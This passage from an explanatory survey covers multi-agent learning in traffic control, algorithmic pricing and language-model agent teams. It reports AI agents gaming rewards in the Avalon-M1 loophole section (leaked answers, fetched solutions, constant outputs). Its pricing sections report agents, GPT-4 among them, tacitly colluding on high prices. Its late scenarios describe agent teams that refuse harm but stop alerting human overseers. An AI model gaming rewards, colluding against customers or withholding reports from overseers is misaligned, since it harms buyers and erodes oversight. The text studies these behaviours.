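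Ten of the signs have a lower legal maximum, which triggers the third rule whenever traffic flows freely. The other 57 displayed the policy's choice unchanged about 98% of the time. This fell to 93% in the westbound morning peak and 87% in the eastbound afternoon peak, so corrections were most frequent when the road was busiest. Even 2% amounts to more than 3,000 corrections a day. The percentages also make the policy look somewhat better than it is, because the system applies the first rule before the policy makes its choice, and Zhang and colleagues count the result as the policy's own.

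They also found that sensor readings from the road differed from the simulator's more than readings from different real days differed from each other. They call the policy robust to this mismatch because the guards seldom intervened. The rarity of interventions is evidence that the policy rarely broke the operating rules, but not that it made traffic safer or faster.

The report gives no measured effect on crashes or travel times. In simulation, traffic moved better under the learned policy than under the rule-based controller first used on the motorway. Variable speed limits can reduce crashes without any learning, and Zhang and colleagues cite a Belgian study that found 18% fewer injury crashes after the limits were introduced. To show what MARL adds, the operators would have to compare it with the older controller on the road, perhaps by alternating the two weekly.

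### Why the working systems work

The motorway systems had narrow tasks. A sign shows one of five numbers, and a test car adjusted its speed while a person steered. With so few choices, engineers could list many of the unacceptable ones and block them. That would be much harder for a robot that moves freely among people.

Their designers also removed some of the difficulties of having several agents. The speed-limit system runs all its agents on one computer in a fixed order, starting with the sign furthest downstream. Each agent therefore receives the next sign's choice before making its own, and the agents can't get out of sync as the craft robots did. The test cars were spread thinly through traffic and had little need to coordinate. These are good engineering choices, but they make the systems weak evidence for settings where many independent robots must act at once.

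The systems that worked included guards and human supervision. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) notes that the 100-car test took several months to plan so that the cars could go out safely. A buyer who copied only the policy from one of these systems would have something that nobody had tested alone. The guards cover only the mistakes their designers anticipated. The second rule on Interstate 24, as published, acts only when the policy picks 30 or 70, so it would not correct the policy for needlessly picking 50 on a clear road.

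### What a short trial can miss

A short trial may end before a rare failure occurs, and it covers a limited range of conditions. The 100-car test took place in one week of November, and the detailed data on the speed-limit signs cover early March to late April. Neither period includes the summer holidays, and a fault that appears only in snow or when several sensors fail together could easily have gone undetected.

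Supervision can also hide failures. If a driver brakes early or an operator overrides a sign, the trial records a safe outcome. Testers need to log every intervention and work out what would have happened without it, which is difficult when other drivers would have reacted too.

Other problems may appear only when more agents are in use. Automated cars mostly meet human drivers when they make up 5% of traffic, but at 50% they would often follow one another. A controller trained behind a recorded human driver would then be responding to copies of itself. Because the copies share a policy, if one car brakes too hard when a lorry cuts in, the others are likely to do so too, and several in a row could create the kind of wave they were meant to remove. Even a long trial at 5% would give little warning of this.

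## Pricing algorithms that learn in the same market

Agents can do what their owners want and still harm other people. Suppose two petrol stations each let an algorithm set prices and reward it for profit. If both algorithms learn to keep prices high, both owners are satisfied and drivers pay more. The stations face a social dilemma in which undercutting the other station counts as defecting. Researchers wanted the agents in the simulated dilemmas to cooperate, but here the public is better off if they defect.

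Economists call it *tacit collusion* when firms keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. Competition law generally prohibits collusion only when there is an agreement, so it may be legal for two algorithms to reach high prices on their own.

### The repeated pricing game

Much of the research uses a market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In every period, each firm $i$ chooses a price $p_i$ without knowing what the others will choose. Its sales are

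$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{\sum_j e^{(2-p_j)/0.25} + 1},$$

where the 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so the firm's profit is $(p_i - 1)q_i$.

In the single-period equilibrium, two firms each charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.93 and earn 0.337 from each. But if both firms charge 1.93, either can cut its price to 1.66 and earn 0.412 for one period, while the other's profit falls to 0.200.

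Repetition gives a firm a reason not to undercut. It would gain 0.075 once, but if its rival then charged the competitive price forever, it would lose 0.114 in every later period. Undercutting therefore doesn't pay if

$$0.114\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 0.075,$$

which holds when the discount factor $\gamma$ is above about 0.4. Calvano and colleagues used 0.95.

They measure collusion by the *profit gain*:

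$$\Delta = \frac{\text{observed profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}.$$

If both firms earn 0.320, the profit gain is (0.320 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or about 85%. Competitive pricing gives 0% and perfect collusion gives 100%. The measure can be misleading when prices go too high. If both firms charge 2.35, they lose so many customers that each earns only the competitive profit of 0.223, so the profit gain is zero even though buyers pay far more than the competitive price.

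### Agents that learned to keep prices high

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple method in which each agent keeps a table of estimated returns. Their agents could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible states and, with 15 prices to consider in each, 3,375 entries. After each period, the agent updates one entry:

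$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\text{profit} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

The agents began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the price with the highest estimate. They knew nothing about the market and couldn't communicate. A run ended when both agents' preferred prices had stayed the same in every state for 100,000 periods. With intermediate settings for the speed of learning and the amount of experimentation, runs lasted 850,000 periods on average.

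Across 10,000 combinations of those settings, the average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%. Agents with no memory, or with a low discount factor, priced almost competitively. This suggests that the high prices depended on how agents expected their rivals to react.

Calvano and colleagues tested those reactions by forcing one agent in each trained pair to cut its price for a single period. The other agent cut its own price in the next period, typically from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first agent's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned to punish price cuts. Many economists use such punishment to distinguish collusion from prices that happen to be high.

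### Whether the agents really punish price cuts

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute this reading. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market, froze the policies, repeated the test and got the same result. When they then forced one agent to *raise* its price, the other agent cut its own price in 960 pairs, just as it did when undercut. In about nine in ten pairs, the two policies led back to the same prices from any starting point, so a return to high prices after a cut is weak evidence of a strategy for punishing cuts.

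The researchers also calculated each agent's best response to its partner's frozen policy. A single price cut didn't raise profit in 92% of pairs, but the best longer plan raised it by 17.5% on average. Prices stayed high because neither agent had tried that plan.

The two studies differ on how close the agents were to an equilibrium. In their main setting, Calvano and colleagues found that about half the pairs were playing best responses to each other, at least at the prices they charged. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found one such pair in 1,024. They think the earlier calculation considered only one-step changes. They also trained their agents differently, but when they trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, an agent could still gain 10.4% by switching to the best plan.

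The dispute makes no difference to buyers, who pay the high price either way, but it matters to anyone trying to bring prices down. An agent that has learned a punishment strategy could use it in a new market, whereas a habit that two agents share disappears when one leaves.

Cross-play supports the idea of a shared habit. When Calvano and colleagues paired agents from separate runs, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. Agents in Hanabi and Overcooked fail to coordinate in the same way, but here the failure benefits the public. The pricing agents were still learning, however, and they returned to high prices in less than a tenth of the original training time, though with slightly lower profits than before.

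### Slow learning and simple markets

One objection is that no firm would wait 850,000 periods. With a new price every five minutes, that would take about eight years, and the firm would lose money on random prices for much of that time. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning ends, and that firms can train their algorithms in simulation first. The cross-play result weakens the second reply, because an agent trained against a simulated rival would lose most of its coordination when it faced a real one. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that agents with neural networks learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learning agents did, but only in some runs.

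The market is also much simpler than real ones. Calvano and colleagues tested several complications:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms, steady demand | 85% |
| One firm has half the other's costs | 76% |
| Demand varies strongly at random | 70% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| Four firms | 56% |

Every complication reduced collusion, but none came close to eliminating it. The researchers introduced them one at a time, though, and a real market may have all of them at once. The number of available prices also matters. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased it from 15 to 200 and kept training at two million periods, average prices fell from 64% to 23% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

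### Language models as pricing agents

Language models largely remove the objection about slow learning, because they can start setting sensible prices without any training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in Calvano's market for 300 periods. They gave each agent the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. They instructed it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperating with a competitor or avoiding price wars.

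The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, which brought profits close to those of a monopoly. A shop owner could easily write either version without thinking about collusion.

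The agents' notes included plans for later periods. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in these plans mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars and deleted its other notes. The next price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes had some influence, but these changes are far smaller than the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so the notes don't fully explain the result.

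In February 2026 the researchers repeated the GPT-4 experiment with the newer GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions. Prices still averaged about 1.79.

Other experiments show that the outcome depends heavily on how a firm sets up its agent. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found prices near the monopoly level in some configurations and at the competitive equilibrium in others. Some of the competitive configurations gave agents summaries of past prices, which seemed to make coordinating on high prices harder.

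### Mixing different algorithms

In most of these experiments, all the firms used the same algorithm, which Calvano and colleagues acknowledged might make coordination easier. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether it does in markets of four firms, using inexpensive models from four companies in 11 combinations with 20 runs each. When all four firms used the same model, the profit gain was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. The GPT markets had no profit gain, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

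Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets with two Gemini agents and two of another model were more collusive than the corresponding single-model markets, while those with two Claude agents were less collusive. Only the market with one agent from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, the Gemini agents kept prices high but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents, which charged a few cents less. An owner might replace a Gemini agent for earning too little, even though its high prices were helping its competitors.

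*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives more reason to expect that differences between agents will limit collusion. When one agent aimed for long-run profit and the other only for immediate profit, the first settled at a price of 1.65, well below the collusive benchmark of 1.80. The two papers are compatible because the effect depends on how the agents differ. One agent that seeks only immediate profit can pull prices down, but two agents that seek long-run profit may still keep them up, even if they come from different companies. Firms choose their own software, so nobody can count on a mix that lowers prices.

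### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) is a field study of petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in a shorter article of the same title that the study used public price data collected by a government unit.

Those data don't record which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from abrupt, lasting changes in features of each station's pricing. Most of the changes occurred around the time the software became widely available, which makes the inference more plausible. But a station that changed its pricing for another reason could be mistaken for an adopter.

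Comparing adopters with other stations would also be unreliable, since a station might buy the software because its margins were already changing. The researchers therefore used decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it. Headquarters choose for many stations at once, so their decisions should depend less on conditions at any one station.

In a 2020 working paper on the same study, Assad and colleagues estimated that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, they found:

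| Stations that adopted | Change in the market's average margin |
|---|---|
| One of two | none |
| Both | +28% |

For example, a margin of 8 cents a litre would rise to about 10 cents if both stations adopted pricing algorithms. Harrington (2024) quotes a later version of the study, which found that margins in markets with three stations also rose only if all three adopted them.

If the software had raised margins by cutting costs or predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too, but they did not. Softer competition fits the results better, and the simulations had suggested that it could happen. The German study adds an estimate of the size of the effect in a real market, which nobody had designed to produce collusion.

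### What the petrol data leave open

At least three mechanisms could produce the German pattern. The algorithms may have learned by trial and error to keep prices high, as in the simulations. They may have followed a fixed rule, such as matching any price cut within minutes, so that a rival would gain little from cutting. Or competing stations may have bought software from the same supplier. Harrington reports that many German stations adopted software from one firm, a2i Systems. A supplier with several customers in a town could influence all their prices through the design of its software, even if it never intended to raise them.

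Price data alone can't show which mechanism was at work, because different algorithms can produce the same prices. In *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) note that information about firms' pricing technology is rarely available. Headquarters may also have changed other policies when they bought the software. Clark and Ershov conclude that adoption "may have softened competition".

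To identify the mechanism, investigators would need the software and a record of when each station used it. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of its market. They could force a price cut, as in the original experiment, but that test alone can make an algorithm appear to have a punishment strategy when it doesn't. They should therefore also force a price rise and test the algorithm against unfamiliar rivals. The simulated market would have to resemble the real one closely. If the algorithm keeps learning, the authorities would also need the version that was setting prices at the time, because a later version may behave differently.

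## Training language-model agents as teams

The pricing agents belonged to rival firms, and each learned from its own profit. Developers of language models also train agents to work together on one task for one user. Usually a lead agent, the *orchestrator*, splits the task among other agents, called *subagents*, which report back. If a user wants the founding dates of 200 companies, the orchestrator might give ten subagents twenty companies each. The work finishes sooner, and no agent has to keep all the search results in its context, the limited amount of text a language model can take into account at once.

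A developer can write instructions for the orchestrator by hand or train it by reinforcement learning. Training runs into the credit assignment problem, because a wrong final answer may come from a bad division of the work, a subagent's mistake or a poor summary. To deal with this, one group of developers recently trained only the orchestrator, while another trained every agent on the same reward.

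### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, took the first approach and describes it in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report on the model. The orchestrator has tools for creating subagents and assigning them tasks. The subagents run on earlier versions of the model with frozen weights. Training treats their replies as input from the environment, like web search results, and reinforces only the orchestrator's choices.

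Moonshot gives two reasons for this design. Some subagents may work badly even when the final answer is correct, or well even when it is wrong, so the answer is a poor guide to what each subagent should change. Training all the agents at once can also be unstable. Freezing the subagents makes the problem much more like single-agent learning, as freezing the victim did in the work on adversarial policies.

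The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}.$$

The first term measures the quality of the final result. The other two address failures that can occur when an orchestrator learns from results alone:

- **Serial collapse.** The orchestrator does all the work itself and never finds out whether delegating would help. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards it for creating subagents.
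- **Spurious parallelism.** Once creating subagents earns a reward, the orchestrator can create many of them without dividing the task in any useful way. This is specification gaming. The term $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards it for subtasks that the subagents complete.

An orchestrator might still collect both extra rewards by handing out trivial subtasks. Moonshot gradually lowers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so by the end of training the orchestrator is rewarded only for the final result. The timing matters because an orchestrator can fall back into working alone as the extra rewards fade, as Zhang (2026) notes in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*. Moonshot has not published its schedule for lowering them.

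Moonshot also limits the number of *critical steps*, which count only the slowest subagent in each stage of the work:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_t \Big( S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i} \Big).$$

Suppose the orchestrator spends one step creating three subagents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The team has taken 53 steps, but only 31 of them are critical. Adding a fourth subagent that takes five steps leaves the critical count at 31, while splitting the longest job into two jobs of 15 steps each lowers it to 16. The orchestrator therefore gains by dividing the work evenly, but not by adding subagents that leave the longest job unchanged.

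Many of the training tasks were too large for one agent to finish within the limits on steps and tool calls. The prompts contained no instruction to delegate, but the orchestrator often had no other practical way to finish.

On broad search tasks, the team scored 79.0% on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster. In its announcement of the model, Kimi says a team can have up to 100 subagents and make 1,500 tool calls. These are the developer's own figures, for a kind of task that divides easily. The scores compare a team with a single agent, so they don't show whether the team would have done better if its subagents had also learned.

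### What frozen subagents leave unsolved

Zhang points out that frozen subagents never get better at their part of the work. If their reports are unclear, the orchestrator can only learn to work around them.

It also leaves the problem of assigning credit for the orchestrator's own decisions. If the orchestrator creates a subagent and the task succeeds, the developer can't tell from the record whether it would have succeeded without one. The same problem arises when the orchestrator works alone. To judge either decision, the developer has to estimate the result of the option not taken, which is also the main difficulty with difference rewards. The developer could judge a single decision by running the task both ways, but an orchestrator may make hundreds in one task.

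Zhang's survey divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to create a subagent, which one to give a task to, what to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Among the 84 works it retained up to May 2026, the survey found none that explicitly trained the decision to stop. The systems stopped when they reached a step limit or received an outside signal that the answer was right. One researcher selected the works, so such a method may exist elsewhere. An orchestrator that hasn't learned when to stop may add to costs by continuing work that no longer improves the answer.

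### How a partner learns to do nothing

Training every agent on the final result brings back the problem of idle agents. Zhang's survey lists free riding among the known failures of language-model teams that share a reward. It also describes orchestrators that send nearly all the work to one subagent because that subagent is slightly better than average.

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied idleness in ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns working on mathematics problems. A planning agent breaks the problem into steps and checks progress, while a reasoning agent does the calculations. Both run on the same model with different instructions, and their only reward is for the final answer.

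After training, the reasoning agent often sent blank replies or repeated what the planner had written, and the planner did almost all the work. This happened even though the agents took turns, which should discourage idleness because an empty reply gives the planner nothing to build on. To measure each agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model from using one agent's message and checked how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents' messages had a substantial effect before training, but afterwards the reasoning agent's messages had much less effect than the planner's.

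The researchers trace the problem to the training formula, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns, $T$, to avoid favouring long conversations. Suppose two conversations start the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/6 in the long one so, all else being equal, training reinforces the choice that led to the short conversation three times as strongly. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent had fewer turns, so the formula reinforced laziness.

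This explanation works for successful conversations but not for failures. A turn in a short failure also has the larger weight, so training should discourage it more. Zhang and colleagues claim that short failures receive the smaller penalty, but this doesn't follow from their formula.

To fix this, they first removed the division by $T$, which reduced laziness but did not end it. They then gave agents credit for messages that influenced what came next. They estimated this influence by comparing the probability of the next message with and without the earlier one, then averaging the result over messages with similar meanings from different conversations. Finally, they trained the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when necessary, because agents that talked more were more likely to be misled by their own early mistakes.

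These are the scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Version of the two-agent system | Score, per cent |
|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0 |
| After ordinary training | 74.4 |
| After ordinary training, with an instruction to avoid trivial replies | 75.6 |
| After training with the full remedy | 78.4 |

The drop after ordinary training is equivalent to three problems and could easily be chance. The difference between ordinary training and the full remedy is equivalent to 20 problems, which is better evidence that the remedy helped but doesn't show which part of the remedy helped most.

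A reward for influence can also reinforce confident mistakes, because they can influence the rest of a conversation as much as good ideas can. The reward for a correct final answer discourages such mistakes only if it has enough weight relative to the reward for influence.

### One reward for up to nine agents

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a whole team together without estimating any agent's contribution. Their company, General Reasoning, built the system on an open Nvidia base model with 120 billion parameters.

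A lead agent called the CEO reads the task, plans an organisation and hires up to eight specialists, such as a "Data Engineer" or a "Quantitative Analyst". All of them run on the same model weights and differ only in their instructions and what they have read and done. They share files and a message board, can send each other private messages, and can read the full record of any teammate's work. The CEO can hire or dismiss specialists at any time.

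The team's reward is the sum of its members' rewards. For each task, the training method compares 16 attempts. When an attempt does better than average, training makes everything its agents wrote more likely, including useless messages and the work of a specialist that contributed nothing. It also makes everything written in a below-average attempt less likely, including good work. Agents can still learn useful habits, because over many attempts these habits appear more often in successful ones, but the signal is noisy, so learning takes a lot of data. Training initially used 200 groups of attempts per update and later used as many as 900.

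Two other features encouraged the agents to work as a team:

- **A penalty for unused places.** Each attempt had a limit on the number of specialists, and the team lost reward for each place the CEO left unfilled. This has the same purpose as Moonshot's reward for creating subagents.
- **A deadline.** Only reward earned before the deadline counted. The limit rose from two hours at the start of training to just over five at the end. Without it, a fast team would earn no more than one slow agent that reached the same result.

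The deadline works best in tasks that give credit for partial progress, such as a programming task scored by the share of tests the program passes. Zarov and colleagues used 147 training environments, including some in finance, software, science and games. The agents worked on 30,509 different tasks over 200 training steps.

### What working as a team added

On 16 benchmarks not used in training, the average score rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% at the end. This average combines results from one agent working alone and from teams with up to two, four or eight specialists, so it measures the model's overall improvement and doesn't isolate the gain from teamwork.

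Comparing the trained model working alone with the same model leading up to eight specialists gives a better idea of that gain. The team did better on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and by an average of 3.6 points over all 16, but the difference varied by task. Some of the scores are shown below, in per cent. In the last column, a single agent had to produce as much text as the team of eight before it could submit an answer.

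| Benchmark | One agent | Up to two specialists | Up to eight specialists | One agent, extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 39.0 | 38.8 |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 37.0 | 33.0 |
| Research reports (DRACO-Internal) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 |
| Finding facts (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 |
| Coding (SWE-Bench Pro, hard) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 23.5 | 29.4 |
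| Coding (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 42.7 |

Teams helped most with work that splits into separate parts. On a third coding benchmark, ProgramBench, the team of eight scored 31.2% and the single agent 30.6%. Two specialists helped on SWE-Bench Pro, but Zarov and colleagues conclude that teams do not help with coding overall. They cite Anthropic researchers, who similarly found that tasks with many dependencies between agents, including most coding, are poorly suited to teams.

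Much of the gain came from doing more computation. The researchers tested extended thinking on 11 of the benchmarks where the team of eight beat the single agent, and it recovered about four fifths of the total gain on those benchmarks. In another comparison, eight agents worked separately and another copy of the model chose the best answer. The team beat this arrangement by an average of less than a point over 14 benchmarks.

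The team's clearer advantage was speed. It took about a third as long as extended thinking and just over half as long as the eight separate agents. For an Olympiad proof, the team took 48 minutes and extended thinking took 132. These times come from a formula that assumes a fixed writing speed for every agent, so actual waiting times could differ.

Zarov and colleagues did not have the computing budget to train a single agent for comparison on the same environments with the same amount of computation. Their results therefore show that the trained model can use a team well, but not that team training made a better model than ordinary training would have.

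Putting a capable model in a team doesn't automatically improve its performance. The researchers gave the same team tools to two other models, and on 12 of the 16 benchmarks each scored lower in a team than alone with those tools. The average drop was 2.7 points for one model and 5.2 for the other. Zarov and colleagues caution that these models may have struggled with the unfamiliar tools rather than with cooperation. The Avalon teams consisted entirely of copies of one model, so their self-play scores are weak evidence of how an Avalon agent would work with another company's agents.

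### Which answer to the credit problem is better?

Avalon-M1 shows that a whole team can be trained despite ambiguous credit. Moonshot's caution may still be reasonable for larger teams, because a shared reward gets noisier as a team grows. If all agents contribute equally and independently, learning what any one agent should do would take roughly 11 times as many attempts with 101 agents (one orchestrator and 100 subagents) as with nine. Zarov and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method alone would work for teams of hundreds.

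We can't tell from the published scores which training method works better, because the two systems use different models, tasks and team sizes. A fair test would train the same model with both methods on the same tasks.

Training every agent lets them develop habits that frozen subagents could not learn. In the Avalon environments where teams built software, "lead engineers" rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. They did much of the building, and the other specialists read their work far more often than one another's. Across training, the share of teams in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. The share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%, though no separate reward encouraged any of these changes.

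These trends contrast with the idle reasoning agent in ReMA. The deadline may explain the difference, because an idle specialist wastes time the team could have used to earn reward, but the studies differ in too many other ways to test this. Offers of help are also easy to count but may not lead to useful work. The researchers built the role of CEO into the system, so the teams had a hierarchy from the start.

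### Deploying more agents than were in training

A team that works well at one size may not work at another, and Zhang's survey describes training at one team size and deploying at another as an understudied problem. According to the survey, Moonshot reported teams of up to 100 subagents for Kimi K2.5 and up to 300 for its successor, K2.6, with up to 4,000 coordinated steps. The K2.6 figures describe what the system can run, and the survey does not treat them as evidence of team size during training.

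Avalon's results are a reason for caution about team size, even within the range used in training. On Olympiad proofs, teams with up to four specialists scored 45.2%, but those with up to eight scored 39.0%. On EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering problems that run for up to 12 hours, average scores were 0.185 for one agent, 0.198 with up to four specialists and 0.181 with up to eight.

Coordination takes up part of the extra capacity. In a simple model that Zarov and colleagues use, each link between two agents takes a fixed share $c$ of an agent's time. If all $n$ agents talk to each other, each spends a share $c(n-1)$ of its time coordinating. If they communicate through a hierarchy shaped like a tree, the average is

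$$\frac{2c(n-1)}{n},$$

which never exceeds $2c$, however large the team becomes. In long training tasks, a CEO with one specialist spent about 12% of working time on coordination. Starting from that figure, a team of nine would spend 96% of its time coordinating if everyone talked to everyone, and 21% if it used a tree. The actual figure was 30%, much closer to the tree.

This suggests that larger teams can remain workable if they organise themselves well, and some evidence supports this. Zarov and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports that scores on 24-hour tasks kept rising, with diminishing returns, as teams grew from one agent to a hundred. But the tree formula leaves out several problems, such as a lead agent receiving more reports than it can read, so a developer who wants to deploy 300 agents has to test a team of that size.

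Assigning credit also gets harder as tasks get longer, because a single final reward gives less information about each step. According to Zhang's survey, most academic methods train on records of about a hundred steps or fewer, while Kimi's teams may take thousands. Methods that assign credit well in academic tests may therefore do worse in large deployments.

### Loopholes in the training tasks

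Avalon's training also produced a great deal of specification gaming. Zarov and colleagues checked their environments before training and then audited them every one to three days from records of what the agents did. They ended up making 305 fixes across 114 environments. Some fixes dealt with crashes and broken tasks, but many closed ways to earn reward without doing the intended work:

- **Leaked answers.** In 60 environments, the agents received some form of the reference answer, often in error messages or feedback.
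- **Borrowed programs.** Some tasks required agents to write a program from scratch. One team's program simply started another program in a different programming language, which did the work.
- **Constant answers.** In one task, a program that reported an error for every input earned 75% of the best honest score. Of 225 attempts, 53 ended with exactly that score.

Closing one loophole often led agents to another. After the researchers removed solutions from the history of one set of software projects, agents fetched the solution from the internet instead in 24 of 66 audited attempts. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The fixes that lasted changed what the task rewarded or made the answer impossible to obtain. For example, the researchers generated new test cases each time and made sure that a constant answer earned roughly zero reward.

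Agents that work alone also exploit loopholes, but collective credit can broaden the effect. If one specialist finds a leaked answer, training reinforces everything its teammates wrote in that attempt, whether or not they used the answer.

Zarov and colleagues found many types of loophole only by studying the agents' behaviour, after code reviews had missed them. Some of the reward that shaped the final model must therefore have come from exploits the researchers had not yet found. They also had to correct faults in the environment that gave honest work a score of zero. Such errors can bias training if they affect some ways of working more often than others.

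### Less trust between agents

Zarov and colleagues tested whether a collective reward makes agents more cooperative in general. They used games that were not part of training and ten versions of the model saved between steps 50 and 200.

In a stag hunt with eight agents, at least six had to choose stag for the hunt to succeed, while hare gave a guaranteed reward. The share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56% during training. On average, groups succeeded in 2.97 of three rounds at first and 1.47 at the end. In their written reasoning, the agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed reward and their doubts about what the others would do, with no increase in open selfishness. Simple learners in the two-player stag hunt drift towards hare for much the same reason.

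In another game, agents chose how much of their money to contribute to a shared fund. Contributions reached 81% at step 100, dropped to 31% at step 150 and ended at about half, close to their level at step 50. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. Training had made cooperation depend more on enforcement and less on trust. Designers can't assume that agents from a team with a shared reward will stay helpful when moved to a setting where each has its own.

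### Refusing to do harm but not reporting it

The most worrying results come from three simulated scenarios that tested whether agents would do something harmful and whether they would tell a human about it. In one, a group could take control from a human committee. In another, engineers had to decide whether to sign a falsified safety report. The last recreated features of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026, and some agents urged the others to join a cyberattack.

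Refusal was almost universal. In 300 runs of the takeover scenario, with 2,400 agents in total, none took control. At least 99% of the engineers refused to sign at every stage of training, and no agent joined the attack. Reporting changed much more:

| Scenario | What counts as reporting | Step 50 | Lowest point | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Runs with a report to an independent inspector | 100% | 7% or less | 7% or less |
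| Falsified safety report | Engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36% | 53% |
| Cyberattack | Runs with a report to the evaluation team | 77% | 0% | 0% |

The fall lasted in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios. In the scenario with the falsified report, reporting recovered to 68% at step 190 before declining again, and the difference between step 50 and step 200 could be due to chance. Each version of the model had 30 runs per scenario, so zero reports in the cyberattack scenario is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, which is still far below 77%.

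The agents usually still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in 97% to 100% of runs up to step 180, although almost none did so by then. At step 200, this happened in only 70% of runs.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents became insular because training never rewarded them for contacting anyone outside the team. This is plausible, but the experiment included no comparison with a single agent trained on the same tasks, so it can't show that the collective reward was responsible. Long training on any task that never rewards reporting might have the same effect.

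A safety test that measured only refusal would have rated all ten versions of the model about equally. But whether agents also report danger matters when developers count on them to watch each other. If one agent starts doing something dangerous, its teammates may refuse to join in without alerting humans.

Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding agents for reporting problems to outsiders. That reward could have loopholes too, since agents rewarded for every report could learn to raise false alarms. The designers would also need scenarios in which nothing is wrong.

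## How groups of language-model agents behave outside their training conditions

The Avalon-M1 agents trained together, but many language-model agents work with others they never trained with. A company may put twenty copies of a finished model on one project, or its agents may meet another company's agents in a market. Huang, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that such groups can fail in ways that cannot be reduced to any individual agent. If so, testing a model alone isn't enough to tell a developer how it will behave in a group.

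Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers placed finished models together without further training. These experiments test whether habits from a model's earlier training, which may have included some work with subagents, carry over to a group, so they don't test MARL directly. The exception is OpenAI's analysis of its Hugging Face incident, which concerns behaviour that training reinforced while agents were affecting each other.

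### Withholding help that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, placed ten copies of one model in a game with no social dilemma. The agents hold 100 pieces of information between them, and a public directory lists who has what. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. Asking for a piece and sending one are both free, and the sender keeps a copy. An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits, so sending a piece doesn't change its own revenue. Every agent is instructed to maximise the whole group's revenue.

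If an agent asks for its missing pieces in one round, it can submit the task in the next. Ten cooperative agents should therefore complete about 10 × 2 × 20/2 = 200 tasks over 20 rounds. A simple program completed 204 by always asking, sending and submitting.

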